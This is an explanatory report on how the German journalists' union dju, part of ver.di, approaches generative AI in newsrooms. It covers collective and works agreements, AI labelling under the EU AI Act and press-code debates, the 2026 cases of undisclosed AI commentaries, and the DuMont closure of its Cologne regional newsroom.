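# The German journalists' union dju (ver.di) on generative AI in journalism

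## What is the dju, and what can it do about AI in newsrooms?

The Deutsche Journalistinnen- und Journalisten-Union (dju) is the journalists' union within ver.di, the German services union (Vereinte Dienstleistungsgewerkschaft). It represents employed editors, trainees and freelance journalists. German newsrooms now widely use generative AI, systems that produce text, images, sound or video from a prompt using patterns learned from large bodies of existing work. The dju wants binding rules for that use. Some of a German union's tools can legally bind an employer, while others can only put pressure on one, so what the dju can achieve on a given demand depends largely on which tools it can use.

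The printing workers' union IG Druck und Papier founded the dju in 1951. That union merged into the media union IG Medien in 1989, which was one of the five unions that formed ver.di in 2001. The dju is therefore part of a much larger union, and can draw on ver.di's name, lawyers and strike fund when it bargains. Danica Bensmail, its federal managing director, speaks for it publicly on AI. One of its two chairs, Lars Hansen, is an editor at the newspaper group Funke.

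ver.di also publishes a magazine on media policy, *Menschen Machen Medien*, or M for short. M prints dju statements next to its own journalism, so an article in M is not automatically a dju position. One of its 2026 issues, Menschen Machen Medien's *Einstieg in den Journalismus* (2026), gives an idea of the size of the trade: by the official household survey, 157,000 people worked in editorial jobs and journalism in 2024. That count takes in authors and publishing-house editors, so the number of journalists the dju could hope to organise is smaller.

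The dju competes with the Deutscher Journalisten-Verband (DJV), the other large German journalists' organisation, which is both a union and a professional association. Unlike ver.di, the DJV does not belong to the trade union confederation DGB. It admits people who practise journalism as their main occupation. Both organisations negotiate with newspaper publishers, often in parallel, but each takes its own position on AI. In *Gastbeitrag made by KI?*, for instance, the DJV advised newsrooms not to publish politicians' guest articles if they suspected that AI had written them. The advice followed a report in *Der Spiegel* about guest articles by the federal economics minister.

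ver.di organises staff at the public broadcasters through a separate broadcasting section, which has a unit at each station. These units bargain for technicians and production staff as well as journalists. The dju can demand AI rules for public broadcasters, but turning that demand into a contract would mostly be the broadcasting section's job.

### What can bind an employer

The dju's strongest tool is the collective agreement, a binding contract between a union and an employer or employers' association. Under the Collective Agreements Act, its terms apply directly to union members at the companies it covers, and an employer cannot undercut them in an individual contract. According to Menschen Machen Medien, agreements for trainee journalists set the length of the traineeship, the content of the training, the seminars and the pay, which at many of the companies concerned is roughly €2,200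 a month before tax in the first year and €2,500 in the second. A collective agreement could also include a clause on AI, such as a right to training on new tools or protection against dismissal when software takes over a task. The union can call a strike for such a clause unless an agreement still in force already covers the subject.

A collective agreement binds only publishers that signed it or belong to an association that signed it on their behalf. Regional newspaper publishers' associations offer membership without collective bargaining, and a publisher can also move editorial work into a subsidiary that no agreement covers. Freelancers are harder still to cover. The Act allows collective agreements for freelance journalists who depend economically on one client, which means earning at least about a third of their earned income from that client, so a freelancer who spreads work over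 five or six papers is not covered.

The dju also acts indirectly, through works councils. Employees elect the council, and the union trains council members, advises them and helps them through disputes. A works agreement, which is a contract between the council and the employer, covers union members and non-members alike. The Works Constitution Act obliges an employer to inform the council in good time about plans to use AI, and lets the council call in an expert when it has to assess an AI system. Under an older and more important rule, an employer needs the council's consent to introduce technical equipment that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation board decides. Many AI tools fall under this rule simply because they record who entered what, and when.

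But the rule has gaps. In January 2024 the Hamburg labour court refused to stop a company from letting its staff use ChatGPT through private accounts in a web browser. The employer could not see the data in those accounts, so the court found no monitoring that would give the council a say. The council's right over monitoring also does not let it decide whether a machine should write the weather report or the match summary. In companies that publish news and opinion, the editorial exemption narrows the council's powers further. Freelancers cannot vote for the council, and its agreements do not cover them. At public broadcasters, staff councils do the equivalent job under separate laws.

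Media houses have also written their own AI guidelines, which are easily confused with works agreements. The difference is important for employees because a publisher can rewrite its guideline whenever it likes, but has to give notice to end a works agreement. Where the works council has a right of consent, the agreement's terms normally stay in force until new ones replace them. *Künstliche Intelligenz und Beschäftigte im Journalismus* (Steinhau, Binder and colleagues, 2024) examines such voluntary guidelines alongside position papers, research literature and interviews with experts. Its questions include how works councils take part.

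### What can only apply pressure

Lobbying binds no employer until a legislature acts. A recent example comes from ver.di as a whole, not the dju. In autumn 2026 the BDZV, the association of German newspaper and digital publishers, asked the federal government for firm commitments on press subsidies and for a "press check" on draft laws. ver.di supports subsidies, above all for new digital journalism, but replied that any publisher receiving them should first pass a "journalism check", as *Presseförderung mit Journalismus-Check* (Menschen Machen Medien, 2026) reports. Such conditions are attractive to a union because they could reach publishers that have no collective agreement, though they would not affect publishers that take no subsidy.

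The dju's other option is to work through the Press Council (Deutscher Presserat), the self-regulatory body that judges complaints against German print and online media under its press code. The dju sponsors the council together with the DJV and the publishers' associations, so it helps write the code and judge complaints. The council's heaviest sanction is a public reprimand, which publishers that have accepted the code agree to print. The council cannot impose fines, and its remit does not cover staffing, pay, software purchases, or radio and television.

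The dju also shares the Press Council with the employers' side, so the council's positions are not the dju's. In June 2026, the council opposed a general duty to label AI texts, according to ntv's *Presserat lehnt generelle Kennzeichnungspflicht für KI-Texte ab* (2026). Five days earlier, taz's *Nicht kenntlich gemacht* (2026) had reported that the Berlin daily *Tagesspiegel* was relieving a former editor-in-chief of his duties over undisclosed AI commentaries.

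### How much German newsrooms use AI

The highest figure in circulation for AI use in German newsrooms comes from the publishers. According to BDZV/Retresco's *KI-Reifegrad-Report 2025* (2025), presented in October 2025, 96% of German media houses use AI in the newsroom, 11% more than the year before. Retresco sells software that generates text, so it has a commercial interest in showing that AI use is already widespread. The report compares the 96% with 9% for the German economy as a whole, but the 9% refers to generative AI, while the 96% refers to AI of any kind, which can include a transcription program.

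The same report includes a second, more informative question about how many items the newsroom had created or edited with AI in the previous week.

| Type of item | None | 1–50 | 51–150 | Over 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 11% | 53% | 15% | 21% |
| Images | 36% | 55% | 8% | 2% |
| Video | 62% | 30% | 6% | 2% |
| Audio | 70% | 21% | 6% | 4% |

More than a third of the newsrooms used AI on more than fifty texts in a single week, and a fifth used it on more than 150. For text at least, they have moved from experiment to routine production. The numbers don't show how much of the work AI did, because "created or edited" covers both an article written from a prompt and a reporter's own article that a program shortened by two lines. The difference matters to the dju because the first replaces paid writing, while the second may save a sub-editor a few minutes.

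Surveys of individuals give lower figures. In news aktuell's *Künstliche Intelligenz im Journalismus* (2025), 70% of 775 respondents said they already used AI tools in their daily editorial work. The headline wrongly gives this as "70 per cent of newsrooms", but the survey counted people, several of whom may share a newsroom. The Swiss edition has the same totals, so some respondents may well work outside Germany. Those who used AI used it mainly for translation and transcription, and hardly at all for audio production or managing reader communities. This is consistent with AI mostly supporting reporting, at least as of 2025.

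The newest figure, from October 2026, comes from a survey of just under 130 media workers by Correctiv, a non-profit investigative newsroom, and *journalist*, the DJV's magazine. About 80% of respondents use AI repeatedly (*Umfrage von Correctiv und journalist*, 2026). Even if the sample had been random, the result could be off by about seven percentage points in either direction, and people who already use AI are probably more likely to answer a survey about it. I would not read the difference between 70% and 80% as a trend, because the two figures come from different samples and different questions.

 

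A lack of skills is another problem. *BR-Befragung zu KI in Medienhäusern*, a survey that the Bavarian public broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk published in September 2026, found that people in the industry see opportunities in their daily work with AI, but also risks and gaps in their own skills. Collective agreements for journalists already regulate training, so the union would not need a new legal basis to negotiate over AI training.

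### The union's position from 2023 to 2026

The magazine M (Menschen Machen Medien) covered AI in journalism at length in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. *#krassmedial KI im Journalismus* (2023) covers automated research, ethical trade-offs, IT security and copyright protection, and one of its articles is headlined "Responsibility stays with the human". The magazine also addressed its own practice in a notice to readers titled "M and our colleague Artificial Intelligence". Any rules the magazine sets for itself apply only to its own editorial office and do not bind publishers.

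ver.di as a whole issued a position paper on AI in the same year. It speaks for a union whose members also include actors, authors and musicians, and ver.di's demand for payment when developers train AI on creative work concerns all of them.

The dju published its own list in 2026 as "dju legt 5 Punkte für KI-Einsatz vor" ("dju presents five points for the use of AI"). A statement of 8 October 2026 links to the list without repeating the points, and searches by title and subject found no copy of the text. Its exact date and occasion are also unclear. The running numbers of M's online articles suggest that it appeared before August 2026, when the publisher DuMont announced that it would close a company that supplied local pages to its Cologne paper.

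The October statement, Menschen Machen Medien's *Grenzen der KI im Journalismus* (2026), shows that the dju now emphasises who decides how AI is used. Bensmail argues that publishers may use AI only to the extent that newsroom and publisher have bindingly agreed. In her view, managements devalue journalistic work when they introduce AI without rules or override existing agreements. She does not call for a ban, and a newsroom could agree to extensive use of AI and still meet her condition.

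It leaves open, though, who would sign for a newsroom, which is not a legal person and cannot sign a contract itself. The works council or the union could sign, as could, at some papers, an elected editorial committee acting under a statute that gives journalists a say in how the paper is run. The choice matters most for Bensmail's second complaint, that managements ignore what they have agreed. A works council can take a breach of a works agreement to the labour court, whereas journalists who have only a management guideline will usually have to rely on persuasion.

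## Does the dju want readers to be told when AI was used?

The dju's October 2026 statement in Menschen Machen Medien leaves it unclear whether the union wants readers to be told. Bensmail called for binding agreements on AI use but did not mention labelling, which means telling the audience that AI produced or substantially altered an item. A newsroom could meet her condition by agreeing to label all such items or none of them. She also did not specify how much AI involvement should lead to a label or who is responsible for mistakes. The five-point list may be more specific.

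Other parts of ver.di have come closer to the subject. The headline "Responsibility stays with the human", from the AI issue of Menschen Machen Medien (2023), is at least a position on who answers for mistakes, but it belongs to the magazine. In a flyer (ver.di, 2023), the union's culture workers contrast AI output, which is based on probabilities, with human creativity, which is based on learning, experience and cooperation. If the two differ that much, audiences have a reason to want to know which they are getting, but the culture workers use the contrast to argue for good working conditions and pay.

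Together, these texts suggest that the emphasis has moved since 2023 from who is responsible for AI content to who decides on its use. The evidence is thin, because the 2023 headline comes from M and the 2026 demand from the dju. The two ideas are also compatible.

### The June 2026 cases

In June 2026 two national newspapers removed opinion pieces over undisclosed AI use. The *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* (FAZ) learned only after publishing a guest article by Mario Voigt, the state premier of Thuringia, that it had been written with the help of AI, according to DW's *Germany's media rocked by AI scandal* (2026). A few days later it emerged that Stephan-Andreas Casdorff, a former editor-in-chief and publisher of the *Tagesspiegel*, had used AI to write commentaries. The paper relieved him of his duties, suspended his columns until further notice and took several offline while it examined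 them.

Casdorff apologised, and said he should have disclosed the AI use and therefore not let the texts appear. Under the *Tagesspiegel*'s guidelines, as its editors explained them, authors must always be responsible for the judgement, the weighing of information and the writing, so a label would have been honest but would not have made the columns acceptable. The paper was enforcing a limit on what AI may do. Bensmail also wants limits, but she wants newsroom and publisher to agree on them.

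Mathias Döpfner, chief executive of the publisher Axel Springer, prompted an AI to write a polemic against the FAZ for removing Voigt's article, then published it under his own name. The polemic described the removal as a desperate attempt by the "stagecoach-lobby" to ban the car. Döpfner evidently thinks that a byline can name the person who commissioned and endorsed a text, even if someone or something else wrote it.

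He has a point about politicians. Their staff have long drafted guest articles, so readers never had much assurance that a state premier wrote every line himself. The argument is much weaker for a columnist, whom the paper pays for his own judgement. Vera Katzenberger, a media researcher at Leipzig University, told DW that people buy newspapers for the expertise and perspective of particular writers, and could well see undisclosed AI commentary as deception. She wants writers to disclose whether and how they used AI, but thinks editors cannot rely on those disclosures alone, a view the FAZ case supports.

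The dju's October statement is about the closure at DuMont and mentions none of these cases. The Casdorff case still concerns the union. The *Tagesspiegel* called its AI guidelines binding for everyone and enforced them against one of its best-known writers. Less prominent editors could face similar consequences, so they have an interest in rules that clearly distinguish using AI for support from letting it write the piece.

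### The Press Council's objection and the DJV's demand

The Press Council opposes a general labelling duty for AI text because it already holds newsrooms fully responsible for everything they publish. It judges complaints regardless of who created an article or with what tools, as DW reports, so an invented quotation breaks the press code whether it came from a reporter or a language model.

In March 2026, the council publicly censured Axel Springer's website *Business Insider* for an AI-generated report about a mother working from home with a toddler. The site had attributed the report to a named author and later deleted it. The council did not need a labelling rule to act, because it can treat such a text as a breach of truthfulness or due diligence.

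But the council's approach depends on someone noticing a problem and complaining, and readers are less likely to notice if they aren't told that AI wrote the text. It also works best when the content is false. Casdorff was a real columnist who put his name to the texts, and a commentary can be factually correct and still contain none of its author's thinking. The *Business Insider* decision doesn't settle whether that alone would break the code. The code is already stricter about pictures. If readers could mistake an illustration for a documentary photograph, the newsroom has to make clear that it is an illustration.

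Niewendick (2026) complains in the *taz* commentary *KI und die neuen Grenzen im Journalismus* that the industry still has no shared ethic for AI modelled on the press code, and that the press council's latest annual report does not mention AI. The first complaint is partly unfair, because the existing code covers AI texts like any others. But it does hold for the question of how much of a text AI may write, which the *Tagesspiegel* had to answer with its own rules.

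The dju is one of the council's four sponsors, so it could push for a different position but not impose one. Each sponsor nominates seven of the 28 members of the council's plenum. Even if the dju and the DJV both wanted the press code to require labelling, they would still need support from the publishers' side, because together they nominate only half the members.

The Deutscher Journalisten-Verband (DJV) does seem to want readers to be told. According to Vincent (2026), in *AI Texts and Journalism*, it explicitly demands that publishers label texts created with AI, to protect credibility. Its advice on politicians' guest articles goes further. The dju's demand gives journalists a say but does not guarantee readers anything, whereas the DJV's would give readers a label whatever the staff and the employer had agreed.

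Public opinion probably favours the DJV here. A labelling duty heads the list of conditions for accepting AI in journalism in a survey chart published by the federal agency for civic education (bpb, 2024). The DJV's position also has some political support. On 24 June 2026, Lower Saxony's parliament adopted a resolution proposed by the Social Democrats and Greens, *Den Einsatz von künstlicher Intelligenz im Journalismus transparent gestalten* (Niedersächsischer Landtag, 2026), though it does not bind publishers.

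Deciding how much AI use should require a label is difficult. Newsrooms already use AI on so many texts that readers would learn little from a label covering every kind of use. If the label is required only for texts that AI drafted from start to finish, newsrooms could avoid it by rewriting a paragraph.

### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act has required some AI content to be labelled since 2 August 2026. Article 50(4) applies to "deployers", meaning anyone who uses an AI system professionally, so the duty falls on the publisher or broadcaster, not on the company that built the model. The rules for pictures and sound differ from those for text.

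Publishers must disclose deepfakes, which are AI-generated or manipulated images, audio or video that resemble existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. This duty applies even if an editor has checked them first. Satire and fiction need only a notice that does not spoil the work. The European Commission reads the rule broadly in its guidelines of 20 July 2026. According to ZAW (2026), the German advertising federation, an invented person or place needs a label if it could exist in reality, while talking animals and science-fiction scenes do not. The guidelines do not have the force of law.

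For text, a publisher has to work through these steps:

1. Did AI generate or manipulate the text? If not, the duty does not arise.
2. Does the text serve to inform the public on matters of public interest? Political reporting clearly does, whereas a horoscope probably does not.
3. Has the text gone through "human review or editorial control"?
4. Does a person or company hold editorial responsibility for publishing it?

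A publisher must label a text that meets the first two conditions unless it also meets the third and fourth. German newspapers will nearly always meet the fourth because state press laws already require them to name a responsible editor, so in practice their duty to label a text depends on the review.

Under Article 50(5), the label must be clear and distinguishable, reach people no later than their first exposure to the content, and meet accessibility requirements. A sentence in the site's imprint would hardly be enough for an article that needs a label.

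The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 package of changes to EU digital law that Menschen Machen Medien (2026) featured on the cover of its March issue, did not delay these duties. According to the Austrian regulator RTR (2026), paragraphs 4 and 5 took effect on 2 August. Paragraph 2 requires providers of AI systems to make output technically recognisable as AI-generated. The later date of 2 December 2026, which has also passed, applied only to that paragraph and only for systems already on the market. The federal government's summary, the Bundesregierung's *Neue Transparenzpflichten für KI in Deutschland*, refers only to "certain" AI texts that publishers will have to label.

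Breaches can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. Levels of government disagreed over who should supervise the media, since broadcasting and press law belong to the German states. In 2025 the states proposed their own supervision rule in a draft of their media treaty. According to the state chancellery of Rhineland-Palatinate, the private broadcasters' association VAUNET wanted the state media authorities to oversee Article 50 for broadcasting and online media.

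Article 50(4) did not yet apply to the June cases, and it would probably not have helped readers anyway. If an editor at the *Tagesspiegel* read Casdorff's columns before publication, the paper could have claimed the exemption and would not have had to label them.

### One report, edited three ways

Suppose a local newspaper gives a language model the documents from a town council meeting. The model drafts a 400-word report on the closure of a swimming pool, but gives the vote as 21 to 14 when it was 21 to 17.

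| What the newsroom does | Label under the AI Act? | Label in the Press Council's view? | Label under the DJV's demand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes the draft unread | Yes | No | Yes |
| An editor skims it for two minutes and fixes a typo | Unclear | No | Yes |
| A reporter checks it against the minutes, calls two councillors and rewrites it | No | No | Probably |

The wrong vote count gets published if nobody reads the text, and almost certainly if an editor only skims it, because 21 to 14 looks plausible. The paper is responsible for the error under the press code in both cases. The AI Act does not define how thorough a review has to be. A publisher would argue that an editor read and approved the text. A regulator could reply that checking for typos is not reviewing the content. The regulator's reading seems better, since otherwise the exemption would cover nearly everything a newsroom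 publishes.

If the publisher claims the exemption, readers cannot tell the skimmed report from the carefully edited one. Bensmail's condition does not distinguish between the three versions either, because it depends on whether the newsroom and the publisher have agreed to this use of AI, and on what terms.

### What "human review" means in practice

The value of the legal exemption depends on the quality of the review behind it. In *Human in the loop*, Horn (2026) compared the AI rules of German media houses for the media-criticism site Übermedien and found that almost all promise human oversight but hardly any explain what it involves. The *Tagesspiegel*'s rules require a final sign-off in the newsroom for original journalism. In January 2026, ARD, ZDF, Deutschlandradio and Deutsche Welle agreed on a joint two-page AI code whose six points include a promise of editorial control. Neither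 document specifies who checks what, when, and on what basis.

The news agency dpa has gone further. Its public rules contain only the usual promise that a human makes the final decision, but an internal guide lists the approved tools and their uses, and shows the steps of a check with an example. Whoever was responsible for the original text must also check the AI version. That person knows the material and should notice when a summary distorts it, but people easily overlook errors in material they already know, and the rule itself does not require a second person to check.

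Newsrooms traditionally follow the four-eyes principle, under which someone other than the writer releases a text. If a reporter has a model draft an article and then approves the draft, only one person has seen it, even though the process looks like writing followed by editing. Horn points out that a reporter can ask the model an editor's usual questions, such as where a piece of information came from, and will get a polite answer at once. But that answer is also generated text and isn't based on a memory of doing the research.

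Better models make the problem worse. Decades of research on "automation bias" have shown that people who supervise a reliable system increasingly accept its results unchecked, and miss errors they would have caught without the system. An editor will read a model's text very carefully if every third sentence is wrong, but will soon stop checking if the model only confuses a name once a fortnight. This happens with texts like the swimming-pool report, in which everything except one number is right.

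Assigning more staff doesn't guarantee a proper check either. Axel Springer says that 30 people from across its newsrooms look after its AI news portal Upday, but Horn says it copies from other media without naming them, distorts details and takes quotations out of context. The number of items each person has to check and the time they get for each matter more. A union can negotiate over working time and workload, so the binding agreements the dju demands could improve accuracy more than a label would, if they cover checking.

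### The broadcasters' three levels

On 3 December 2026 ARD, ZDF and VAUNET presented joint guidelines on how media companies can implement Article 50(4) and (5). ZDF's press release, *Öffentlich-rechtliche und private Medien stellen gemeinsame Leitlinien für KI-Kennzeichnung vor* (2026), describes three levels: no label, a general transparency notice, and a direct label on the item. The level depends on the risk in each type of case.

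Under the guiding test, audiences should be able to tell when AI has generated or substantially altered an image, video, sound recording or text and the result could be mistaken for reality. An AI-generated video of a politician giving a speech that never took place would meet both conditions, while using AI to correct the spelling of a news item would presumably meet neither.

The test suits pictures and sound better than opinion. An AI-written commentary misleads readers about whose judgement they are reading, not by depicting an event that never happened, and the test, at least as the press release words it, does not clearly cover that. Under the middle level, a general notice, a broadcaster could tell its audience once that it uses AI, and viewers would still not know which report it had used AI for.

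The broadcasters repeat, almost word for word, the January code's sentence that editorial responsibility lies with the human, not the system. M's 2023 headline makes the same point. This principle rules out blaming the software but doesn't specify which human is responsible. If a night editor has to approve forty AI-written items in a shift and lets a false one through, the person responsible could be the editor or the manager who set the quota.

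The guidelines set out a common scheme for deciding when to tell audiences about AI, which Bensmail's October demand does not. They do not meet her condition, because ZDF names only the broadcasters and VAUNET as having written them, and no union or staff council. The BDZV is not a party either, so the scheme does not cover the newspapers at the centre of the June cases.

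## How does the dju want to protect editorial jobs, and what has it achieved?

In October 2026, Bensmail demanded that publishers use AI only as far as newsroom and publisher have bindingly agreed. This would not protect jobs by itself, since a newsroom could sign an agreement under which AI writes the amateur football reports and two editors leave. The protection would come from bargaining, because a publisher that needs the newsroom's signature before it can use a tool has to offer something in return. What the staff can get depends on the subject and on who negotiates. The clauses in this table are illustrations, not dju proposals.

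| Subject | Possible clause | Who could secure it? |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted tasks | AI may transcribe interviews but not draft reports | Works council or union, but the publisher can usually refuse |
| Staffing | No dismissals for three years when AI takes over a task | Union, through a collective agreement |
| Training | Five paid days before a new tool goes live | Works council or union |
| Monitoring | Managers may not use prompt logs to rate individuals | Works council, which has a right of consent |
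| Freelancers | Fees stay the same when AI shortens the work | Union, for freelancers who depend on one client |

In its 2023 position paper, which Steinhau and colleagues quote, the DJV says that media houses may not use AI with the aim of cutting journalists' jobs. It also tells them to avoid producing and distributing news fully automatically, and to appoint someone to check whether they follow the rules.

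That is hard to check, though it sounds stronger than the dju's demand, because it depends on proving a publisher's aim. A publisher that cuts posts and introduces AI in the same month can say it was trying to save the newspaper. Bensmail's condition is easier to check, because a signed agreement either exists or doesn't. But a newsroom with little bargaining power will get a poor agreement.

ver.di as a whole asked for something else in 2023. It wanted a legal framework that lets workforces share in decisions on AI where a system could replace jobs, monitor performance or increase the workload. Staff would then not have to win that right publisher by publisher.

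### The closure at DuMont

The Rheinische Redaktionsgemeinschaft (RRG), whose closure prompted the dju's October statement, was itself created to cut costs. DuMont and the Heinen publishing house merged the local newsrooms of two competing papers, the *Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger* and the *Kölnische Rundschau*, in a joint subsidiary. From 2014 it produced both papers' regional pages for five districts around Cologne. Its staff had no collective agreement until they won one in a long strike, according to *Ein unwürdiges Ende* (Blümel, 2026), an article in the magazine of the DJV's North Rhine-Westphalia branch.

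In spring 2026 Heinen gave up publishing, and DuMont became the RRG's sole owner. The *Rundschau* still had its own newsroom, and *junge Welt* reported that all 50 employees there received notice. Lars Hansen of the dju accused the managers responsible of cold-bloodedness.

On 13 August DuMont's newspaper company, Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger Medien, announced that the RRG would stop work on 30 September. The closure affected 57 full-time posts. Ver.di gives the same figure and says a collective agreement covered all of them. Blümel counts 63 editors and twelve secretaries, which is consistent with 57 full-time posts if many of these 75 people worked part-time.

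According to *Umbau bei Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger Medien trifft 57 Vollzeitstellen* (Knauth, 2026), a report based on material from the news agency dpa, the company's two main reasons were that newspaper circulation had been falling for years and that new technology, including AI, could automate recurring production steps. Editor-in-chief Gerald Selch said, "We automate production steps, not journalism." New digital regional teams would supply the websites, apps, e-paper and printed paper, and the printed local sections would stay the same size.

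The company also said that the RRG's tasks would cease and that nobody would continue them elsewhere. This matters because, under the German Civil Code, employees keep their jobs and conditions when a business or part of one passes to a new owner, but not when the owner closes it. Blümel disputes the company's description and writes that the work went to another DuMont subsidiary. A court would have to look at what moved, such as staff, equipment and tasks, and not just at the company's description.

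The new subsidiary plans about 30 full-time posts, on much worse terms. Blümel calls this less than half the old staffing. That is true if she is comparing the new posts with the 63 editors, but 30 is slightly more than half of the 57 full-time posts.

In August the dju asked for a full account of posts lost and created, binding offers of new jobs, and a fair social plan (severance pay and other help) for everyone else.

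- **Account of posts:** The company did not say how many of the staff it would keep, though the planned size of the new team later became known.
- **Job offers:** All RRG journalists received notice and could apply for the new posts. Some had already done so successfully by mid-August, but an invitation to apply is not a binding offer.
- **Social plan:** The works council obtained one in September. Blümel puts it at the lower end of what is usual.

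The works council's leader, Stefan Lenz, is deputy chair of the regional DJV, so the dju can take little credit for the social plan. Lenz believes DuMont had planned the closure long in advance. New managers had told the staff they would take their time and decide at the end of the year.

In October the media critic Schneider (2026) reported in *Mogelpackung* that the RRG had been replaced by "Digital Content Specialists", who gather regional topics and texts with the help of AI. In one article, the *Rhein-Sieg-Anzeiger* reported on a Siegburg school's project with therapy horses and illustrated it with an agency photograph of five chickens. Schneider found that nearly all the relevant facts in the text were wrong. One article doesn't show how common such mistakes are, and a hurried human can make them too. But a reporter who knew the school would probably have caught them, and the closure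 removed the people most likely to know it.

### Did AI cost these jobs?

In its October statement in Menschen Machen Medien, the dju was cautious about AI's role, citing media reports that it had played a part in the decision. The company's own announcement is better evidence because it names automation with AI as part of the new set-up. This shows that management expected AI to do some of the work, but it does not show that DuMont would have kept the RRG without AI.

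There are good reasons to doubt that it would have. The papers were losing circulation, and once DuMont controlled both titles it had less reason to pay for separate reporting. AI may explain part of the fall from 57 posts to 30, but the 30 new posts are also cheaper because they come with lower pay and worse terms, which AI can't explain.

When Hansen attacked the closure in late August, in Menschen Machen Medien's *Leeres Wort des Reichen Pflicht* (2026), he blamed publishers who keep finding new reasons to cut posts. He listed "technical progress" among those reasons but did not mention AI. His other example was Axel Springer, which was closing the regional newsrooms of *Die Welt* in Hamburg and North Rhine-Westphalia. He said Springer justified this by the need to prevent possible losses. He also pointed out that publishers more often leave vacancies unfilled than dismiss people. An agreement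 that only bans dismissals would therefore not prevent most of these job cuts.

The dju emphasised profit when it explained the closure in August, and unregulated AI when it did so in October. The two explanations are compatible, since a publisher can use AI to raise its profit, but the August one fits the evidence better. The pressure to cut costs was already there, and AI probably made a much smaller team look workable to management.

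### What a works council can do

The Works Constitution Act gives a council different rights at different stages. Suppose a company with more than 20 employees, outside the media for now, wants a language model to draft its reports:

1. The employer has to inform the council and discuss the effects on the staff. The Bundestag added an explicit reference to AI here in 2021.
2. Since 2021 the council no longer has to prove that it needs an expert to assess an AI system, though it still has to agree with the employer on who the expert is and what the advice costs.
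3. The employer needs the council's consent if the system can monitor individuals.
4. The council's existing rights over guidelines for hiring, transfers and dismissals also apply when AI helps to draw them up. This is the third AI provision from 2021.
5. If the employer closes a department or introduces fundamentally new working methods, it has to negotiate over whether, when and how to do so. It also has to negotiate a social plan.

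The council can take the social plan to a conciliation board, which can impose one, but the council cannot force the employer to keep the department open. The 2021 law mainly made it easier for councils to learn about AI and assess it, and a council may still have no right to reject a system. Steinhau and colleagues are therefore generous in crediting the law with giving councils important co-determination rights over AI.

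The editorial exemption weakens these rights further at newspapers. It is meant to protect press freedom by leaving decisions about a paper's content to the publisher. The council keeps its rights unless using them would interfere with that freedom, so it can still object to the use of prompt logs to rank editors by speed. Courts also let a council help set editors' shifts, as long as this does not stop the paper from reporting on current events.

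The exemption restricts the council's rights most at the fifth stage. In an exempt company, the council has a right to negotiate only over compensation for the effects of a closure, not over whether and how it happens. The company also does not have to set up an economic committee, through which employees elsewhere learn about business plans early.

The exemption probably covered the RRG, since the company wrote local news. If so, the outcome in Cologne is close to what the law provides. The works council got a social plan but could not stop the closure. The exemption is hard to defend in such a case. Letting a publisher decide what its paper prints is a good reason to limit a council's say over articles, but a much weaker reason to exclude the council from talks about a closure that the publisher justifies by circulation and production costs.

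At public broadcasters, staff councils sign service agreements, the counterpart to works agreements. A service agreement on AI at one ARD station does not automatically apply at another, and no such agreement binds a newspaper.

### What a collective agreement could add

The editorial exemption limits works councils but not unions, so a union can seek a collective agreement on retraining, notice periods or protection against dismissal at a newspaper as it could in a factory. Since a 2007 Federal Labour Court ruling, unions can also strike for their own social plans when an employer closes a site.

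The dju's history includes a precedent from 1978, when IG Druck und Papier, the union that had founded the dju, won an agreement with printing companies and publishers on computerised typesetting after strikes and lockouts. The agreement gave skilled printing workers priority for certain jobs at the new screens for eight years. It did not save typesetting as a trade, but it gave many typesetters time to retrain or reach retirement.

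A union negotiator told Steinhau and colleagues in 2024 that existing agreements did not prevent industrial action over AI, because nobody knew about the technology when they were signed. This argument is plausible when the union is seeking a new clause on AI tools, but weaker where an older agreement already protects staff against job losses from new technology in general.

But DuMont closed the RRG even though it had a collective agreement, won by strike. A clause in that agreement banning dismissals "because of AI" would have led to a dispute over the cause of the dismissals, and DuMont could have cited falling circulation. The clause would also have bound only the RRG, not the sister company with the new posts. To protect jobs in a case like this, an agreement would have to cover the whole group and give staff a right to the new posts on their old terms, whatever reason management gives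 for the change.

### What unions had achieved by December 2026

The 2024 study by Steinhau and colleagues provides an early baseline. They conducted it for the Hans Böckler Foundation, which belongs to the German trade union confederation. They interviewed 19 people between January and March 2024, 17 of them journalists, and analysed twelve sets of AI guidelines, including those of dpa, *Der Spiegel*, ZDF, the DJV and *M*. They chose interviewees from many kinds of media but did not claim the group was representative.

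None of the twelve guidelines was legally binding, and none explicitly addressed how AI affects employees' everyday work. Only a few provided for sanctions, mostly for missing labels. At almost all of the interviewees' companies, staff had no guaranteed say in the introduction of AI, and the union negotiator knew of very few works agreements on generative AI.

Most of the journalists did not see AI as a threat to jobs at the time, though many could imagine job losses later. One described a photo desk whose staff had received offers to cut their hours, on the grounds that most stories no longer needed a photographer. Others suspected publishers of using AI as a pretext for cuts they would have made anyway. These interviews are almost three years old and concern much weaker tools, so they don't show what journalists think after the closure in Cologne.

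In the most recent relevant settlement, ver.di and the broadcaster ZDF agreed on a contract that runs from August 2026 to the end of 2028, as Menschen Machen Medien's *Tarifeinigung beim ZDF* (2026) reports. Permanent staff receive 3% more from August 2026 and another 2.8% from January 2028, plus a one-off payment of €900. Freelancers get the same percentage increases, but the second comes four months earlier. The two sides also extended an agreement on part-time work before retirement until the end of 2030.

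ver.di's account of the settlement does not mention AI, nor does it reveal whether the union asked for an AI clause and ZDF refused. This was a pay round, so the union could still seek separate rules on AI before 2029. It would have to do so without a pay dispute to add pressure.

A limited search found no collective agreement with an AI clause for journalists at newspapers, magazines, news agencies, the ARD stations, Deutschlandradio or Deutsche Welle, and no public record of an employer refusing one. That doesn't prove that no agreements exist, because companies and works councils rarely publish works agreements. Bensmail complains that some managements override existing agreements on the use of AI, which suggests that some exist. The dju has not publicly shown that any agreement saved a job.

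### The employers' case

Publishers argue that refusing AI would lead to more job losses than using it. The 2025 report by BDZV/Retresco says there is no sustainable business model without AI. It also describes growing competition from Google and AI search, which can answer readers' questions without sending them to a newspaper's site. In July 2026, newspaper publishers in North Rhine-Westphalia warned that large platforms were endangering media diversity and asked politicians for help, according to Rundschau Online's *Es ist Zeit zu handeln* (2026).

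DuMont presented the restructuring as a way to secure the printed paper and expand digital services, in an announcement headlined *Print sichern, das Digitale ausbauen* (Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger, 2026). Several journalists in the 2024 study shared the hope behind such plans. They expected AI to take over routine work and leave them more time to meet people and investigate, and they thought regional media needed this relief most because those outlets struggled to recruit.

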